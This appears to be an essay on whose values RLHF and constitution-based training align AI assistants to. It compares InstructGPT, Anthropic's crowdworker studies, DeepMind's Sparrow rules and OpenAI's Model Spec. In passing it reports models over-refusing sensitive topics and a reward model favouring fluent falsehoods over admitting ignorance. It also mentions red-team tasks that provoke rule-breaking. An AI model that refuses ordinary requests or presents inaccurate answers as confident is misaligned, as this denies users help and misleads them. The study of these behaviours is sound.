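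The defence is weaker if the planned next step is the same procedure with more labelers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems that better practice could reduce from those built into the method. It puts the difficulty of recruiting representative evaluators in the first group, and the inability of a single reward function to represent a society whose members want different things in the second. If this is right, a developer who hired a perfectly representative sample of the world's population would still have to decide whose preferences to override.

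Several later methods use more than one score. Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it was hard for one model to learn both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that likewise separates helpfulness from harmlessness and balances the two during training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* presents training with multiple objectives as an answer to conflicting values. These methods make it easier to adjust the balance between criteria, but they don't distinguish between people, who can disagree about what is harmful just as they can about what is good overall. Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion that developers could condition a model on the preferences of particular groups comes closer to answering Casper's objection, although they warned that one group's model might still affect everyone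 else.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. OpenAI's practice in 2022 was in one respect closer to this than its talk of preferences suggests, because it instructed labelers to judge outputs as the work of a helpful customer assistant. But its researchers chose that role and wrote the standards without negotiating with customers, end users or the public.

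## Whom did other laboratories name, and whom do developers name now?

Anthropic and DeepMind were also training assistants on people's judgements around the time OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers taught labelers a standard, while Anthropic's mostly let labelers use their own. DeepMind's researchers wrote rules and asked people whether the model had broken them. Developers have since begun to publish documents on how their models should behave, which makes it easier to see who decides this.

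### Helpful, honest and harmless to whom?

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They worked at Anthropic, which now makes Claude. In their abstract they equated this definition with being "aligned with human values", but in an appendix they defined alignment more carefully, as a relation between two agents that is closer the more similarly the two rank possible outcomes. By that definition an AI has to be aligned with somebody, and they left open whether this should be "users, developers, humanity, etc."

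The word "harmless" raises the same question. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who wants help building a bomb to use on other people. No reply can be both helpful to the person asking and harmless to the targets. They conclude that a single AI very probably can't be fully aligned with any two people, since any two will want some conflicting things. They warn that developers may have to make choices that implicitly favour one answer, and say that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

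The experiments relied mainly on the researchers' own view of the three words. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant as an example for the model to follow. The team also wrote the main test, about 200 pairs of answers with one meant to be better than the other. Contractors compared models in about 6,000 further cases but hardly distinguished the largest model from one a quarter of its size. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable and blamed the contractors' training and incentives. That is plausible, because the contractors had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. But the result could also mean that the larger model was not much more useful for the things contractors asked.

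### Anthropic's crowdworkers

A month after the InstructGPT preprint, many of the same Anthropic researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless". For the most part they let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit".

Crowdworkers talked with the model about anything that text could help with, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful reply. Workers judged replies to their own messages, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant, unlike InstructGPT's labelers. But they were paid to make up these requests, and may not have needed the advice they asked for.

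OpenAI had screened workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked workers' writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. They concentrated on the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. This crowd was therefore in effect smaller than OpenAI's team of about 40 labelers for InstructGPT.

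The researchers later relied on about 30 "select" workers. Half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the researchers recruited only in the United States. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 and none was over 54. When someone asked the finished model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it replied by citing US law and US opinion polls. The researchers thought this was probably because US-based crowdworkers had trained it in English.

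Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues called poor next to OpenAI's figures. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated 73% agreement between researchers and labelers. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so two people would reach 63% if they gave the same answer on about a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest. To reach 73%, they would need to give the same answer on just under half. The comparison is rough because open-ended conversations are harder to judge than summaries, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that their sample was unusually difficult.

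Some of the disagreement was probably noise. The largest reward model was trained on the crowdworkers' choices, yet its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. A model trained on many people's choices tends to average out their individual mistakes.

"As they see fit" also overstates the workers' freedom. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to reward the kind of help a friend or an expert would give, to mark down needless chatter, and never to reward a false statement. In one worked example, a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the assistant gave an exact fare, which it could not know. The instructions called this "a terrible response". The researchers also messaged the select workers every day and discussed difficult cases with them. This guidance was still much lighter than OpenAI's screening and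 training.

Bai and colleagues checked their reward model against what they called an independent standard, a test that Anthropic's researchers had written in 2021. The model chose the answer the test's writers had marked as better 86% of the time. People in another company's study had averaged 75%, so Bai and colleagues described their model as well above human accuracy. But a person who disagrees with Anthropic's answer key about what is helpful or harmless is not necessarily wrong. The model's most noticeable errors were easier to call mistakes. In the worst one, it strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know".

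Under the heading "Alignment with Human Values", the paper's introduction reports that such training has many benefits and almost no drawbacks. In the more modest discussion, Bai and colleagues say they relied on crowdworkers' common sense and avoided the question of how deployed models should behave, which they thought researchers alone should not answer. They suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a dataset of preferences, under a governance structure that gives more of society a say. They contrast this with private companies that make such decisions opaquely and give power to "financially interested parties". The criticism also applied to Anthropic, which was itself a private company.

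### DeepMind's 23 rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, presented Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could cite web pages as evidence for its answers. They divided the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules, including bans on making threats, offering financial advice, and claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. In one task, a rater tried to talk the model into breaking a single rule, then reported whether it had. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations.

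DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules. They started from published research on the harms of language models and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice. The paper credits six people with work that included curating the rules, among them Iason Gabriel, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The raters had no say in the rules, so a rater who thought a chatbot should give financial advice still had to report such advice as a breach.

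Raters had more freedom in a second task, where they picked the best of several ways to continue a conversation. A model wrote the candidate lines for both sides, so raters were also choosing what an imaginary user would say next. Training used both the raters' preferences and their reports of broken rules.

Written rules did not remove the need for judgement. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their discussion of a conversation in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then says they want someone kind, like Sparrow. Sparrow replies that the user is looking for a man and that it is "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that this reply assumed the user was a woman, but withdrew the objection when a colleague pointed out that it made no such assumption. Another then noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it has no gender. They decided that Sparrow had followed the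 rule they first considered but might have broken a different one. Several experts had to confer to reach that conclusion, while a rater usually had to decide alone.

Glaese and colleagues say that a main reason to use rules is that users and affected groups can contribute to them, but they leave this to future work. They designed the 23 rules to test the method and did not consider them ready for a real product. They also point out that the same training could enforce harmful rules just as easily. Developers would therefore have to settle who controls the rules, whether the people affected share that control, and whether they can see which rules apply.

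| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose or checked labelers | Agreement with the researchers' answers, and graded writing | Spot checks of their conversations | A tutorial and comprehension checks |
| Whose request labelers judged | Mostly a customer's | Their own | Their own when testing rules; otherwise mostly a model's |
| Who defined a good reply | Researchers, with labelers inferring what the user wanted | Mostly crowdworkers, with examples from researchers | Researchers through the rules; raters when picking the best reply |
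| Who balanced competing goals | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

The last row is the same for all three laboratories, even though Anthropic gave its workers the most freedom. Its workers decided which replies were helpful and which were harmful, in separate datasets of about 118,000 and 44,000 comparisons. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. No crowdworker chose the balance between the two, and Bai and colleagues found that adjusting it could produce either a model that avoided almost every sensitive subject or one that nearly always engaged. Sparrow's rules made such adjustments easier, because the researchers could change how much each rule counted without collecting new judgements.

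### From crowdworkers' choices to a constitution

Anthropic later introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by judging outputs against principles written by people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't easily tell what values lie behind thousands of crowdworkers' choices. That is an advantage, since people reading Anthropic's 2022 data couldn't easily discover how much the workers valued politeness over frankness, but they could object to a written principle on the subject.

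A published list also makes it easier to see who chose the values. Anthropic put together the original constitution and drew many of its principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration has much broader backing than the preferences of twenty crowdworkers. But Anthropic decided to use it and how to turn its statements about what governments owe people into instructions for a chatbot.

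Some principles refer to humanity directly. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, earlier researchers found that a few general principles about what is good for humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, although specific principles gave finer control. Developers can use such a principle, which names everyone as the beneficiary, without asking anyone what they want. The model then has to work out what is good for humanity from what it learned in training.

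*C3AI* also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. Readers of a constitution therefore couldn't tell how much each principle affected the model.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document last updated in August 2026. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe it as guiding "how OpenAI wants its models to behave". This wording names OpenAI much more directly than the InstructGPT preprint did, where the company appeared only "by proxy" through its researchers.

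The document gives each instruction a level of authority, and the higher level should win a conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order that the company adopted in September 2025, and list no change to it since:

1. **Root:** rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** further rules that customers and users cannot override.
3. **Developer:** instructions from a customer who builds on the model.
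4. **User:** instructions from the person talking to it.
5. **Guideline:** default behaviour that customers or users can change.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the order of priority with two requests. A user can't override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but can generally override a default policy against abuse by asking the model to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun.

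This order, which anyone can now look up, settles some cases that InstructGPT's labelers had to guess at. In the prompt about cancelling a subscription, "user" could have meant the business or the person cancelling. OpenAI now has separate names for the two and ranks the business higher. If the business tells its assistant to offer a discount before cancelling, the assistant should do so unless a higher rule forbids it, even though the person cancelling may not like it.

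OpenAI's mission mentions humanity at large, but its Model Spec gives humanity no level of authority of its own, so people who never use the model depend on OpenAI to write rules that protect them. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it wanted models "aligned with the needs of users and developers" while it advanced its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Its objectives included preventing serious harm to users "or others" and keeping its own "license to operate", so the company's interests count too. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers".

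OpenAI can also rewrite those rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the chain of command now contained all the other rules, so whoever held the top level could change them. OpenAI has since used that power to limit what users can get. In October 2025 it added a top-level section that discourages replies likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

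A lonely person might well prefer the reply that keeps them talking, and InstructGPT's labelers, who were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, might have chosen it. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI's rule puts the person's interests ahead of their expressed wishes. Many people would agree with the rule, but it is still OpenAI's judgement of what is good for its users.

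### Whose reactions still count?

Developers now publish rules for their models, but they still adjust the models in response to people's reactions. In March 2026 OpenAI said that an update to the tone, relevance and flow of ChatGPT's answers "directly reflects user feedback". In January it had shortened one model's thinking time because it saw that users preferred faster responses. These are the preferences of actual users, which the InstructGPT researchers never measured. They also concern what users notice most easily, such as speed, and users may never find out that a faster answer was wrong.

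For more sensitive matters, OpenAI names other people, such as the mental-health experts who it said guided its October 2025 changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. When OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-pro in June 2025, it reported that reviewers in "expert evaluations" preferred the model to the earlier o3 in every category tested. In its release notes, OpenAI credits different groups for different qualities, somewhat as Coyne recommends, but it doesn't explain how it weighs a user's wish for a quick, friendly answer against an expert's advice.

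### Asking the public

Researchers have also tried to get the principles themselves from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public for guidelines on how an AI should behave and had them vote. According to *C3AI*, the researchers then selected guidelines by vote, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model on the result.

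The votes determined which ideas survived, but the researchers had considerable influence over what those ideas became. Four of them turned the public input into a constitution. If participants had voted for both "the AI should respect every religion" and "the AI should tell the truth even if it offends people", the researchers would have had to decide whether to merge the two principles, and their wording could easily have favoured one side. This is a much narrower power than writing all the principles, and anyone with the public input and the constitution can check how the researchers used it.

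According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's, so public input need not make a model worse. The same article warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone else too. RLHF has a similar problem when it pools comparisons into a single score, which also hides the minority's preferences. With a constitution, the minority can at least see which principles were chosen over theirs.

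OpenAI used its exercise to revise the Model Spec, a document it was already using. The September 2025 update included several improvements "based on public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process". But OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept, so in Coyne's terms participants supplied evidence about what people want and had no authority over the outcome.

### Do these documents answer InstructGPT's question?

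The Model Spec gives a better answer to the question of whom a model is aligned to than Ouyang and colleagues could in 2022. It separates customers from users, ranks them, and clearly puts the company's rules first. The labelers and researchers who topped the 2022 list are no longer in the ranking, though people still have to interpret and apply the rules, as the Sparrow team found.

There has been less progress on who *should* decide, a question Ouyang and colleagues left open. The conditions that Glaese and colleagues set out in 2022 are a fair test. Affected people can now see many of the rules, which is a large improvement on instructions that only labelers read. They share in control only as far as a company consults them and accepts their suggestions. The company also decides how that control works, an arrangement Bai and colleagues hoped an independent organization might replace.

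There is a reasonable case for leaving the final word with the company, because it can respond quickly when a model harms someone and can't easily blame the crowdworkers if it has published its rules. An outside body might be slower, and its members would have preferences of their own. But this argument is about responsibility, and it gives no reason to think that the company's rules match what customers, users or the public would choose. A document that only gave the researchers' old role a clearer name would make it just as easy to assign blame.

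Guo and Wolfe introduced OpenAI's evaluations of how well models follow its Model Spec, which they describe as a "north star" that the company keeps working towards. A high score would show that a model does what OpenAI wrote, but someone would have to ask other people to learn whether it does what they want.
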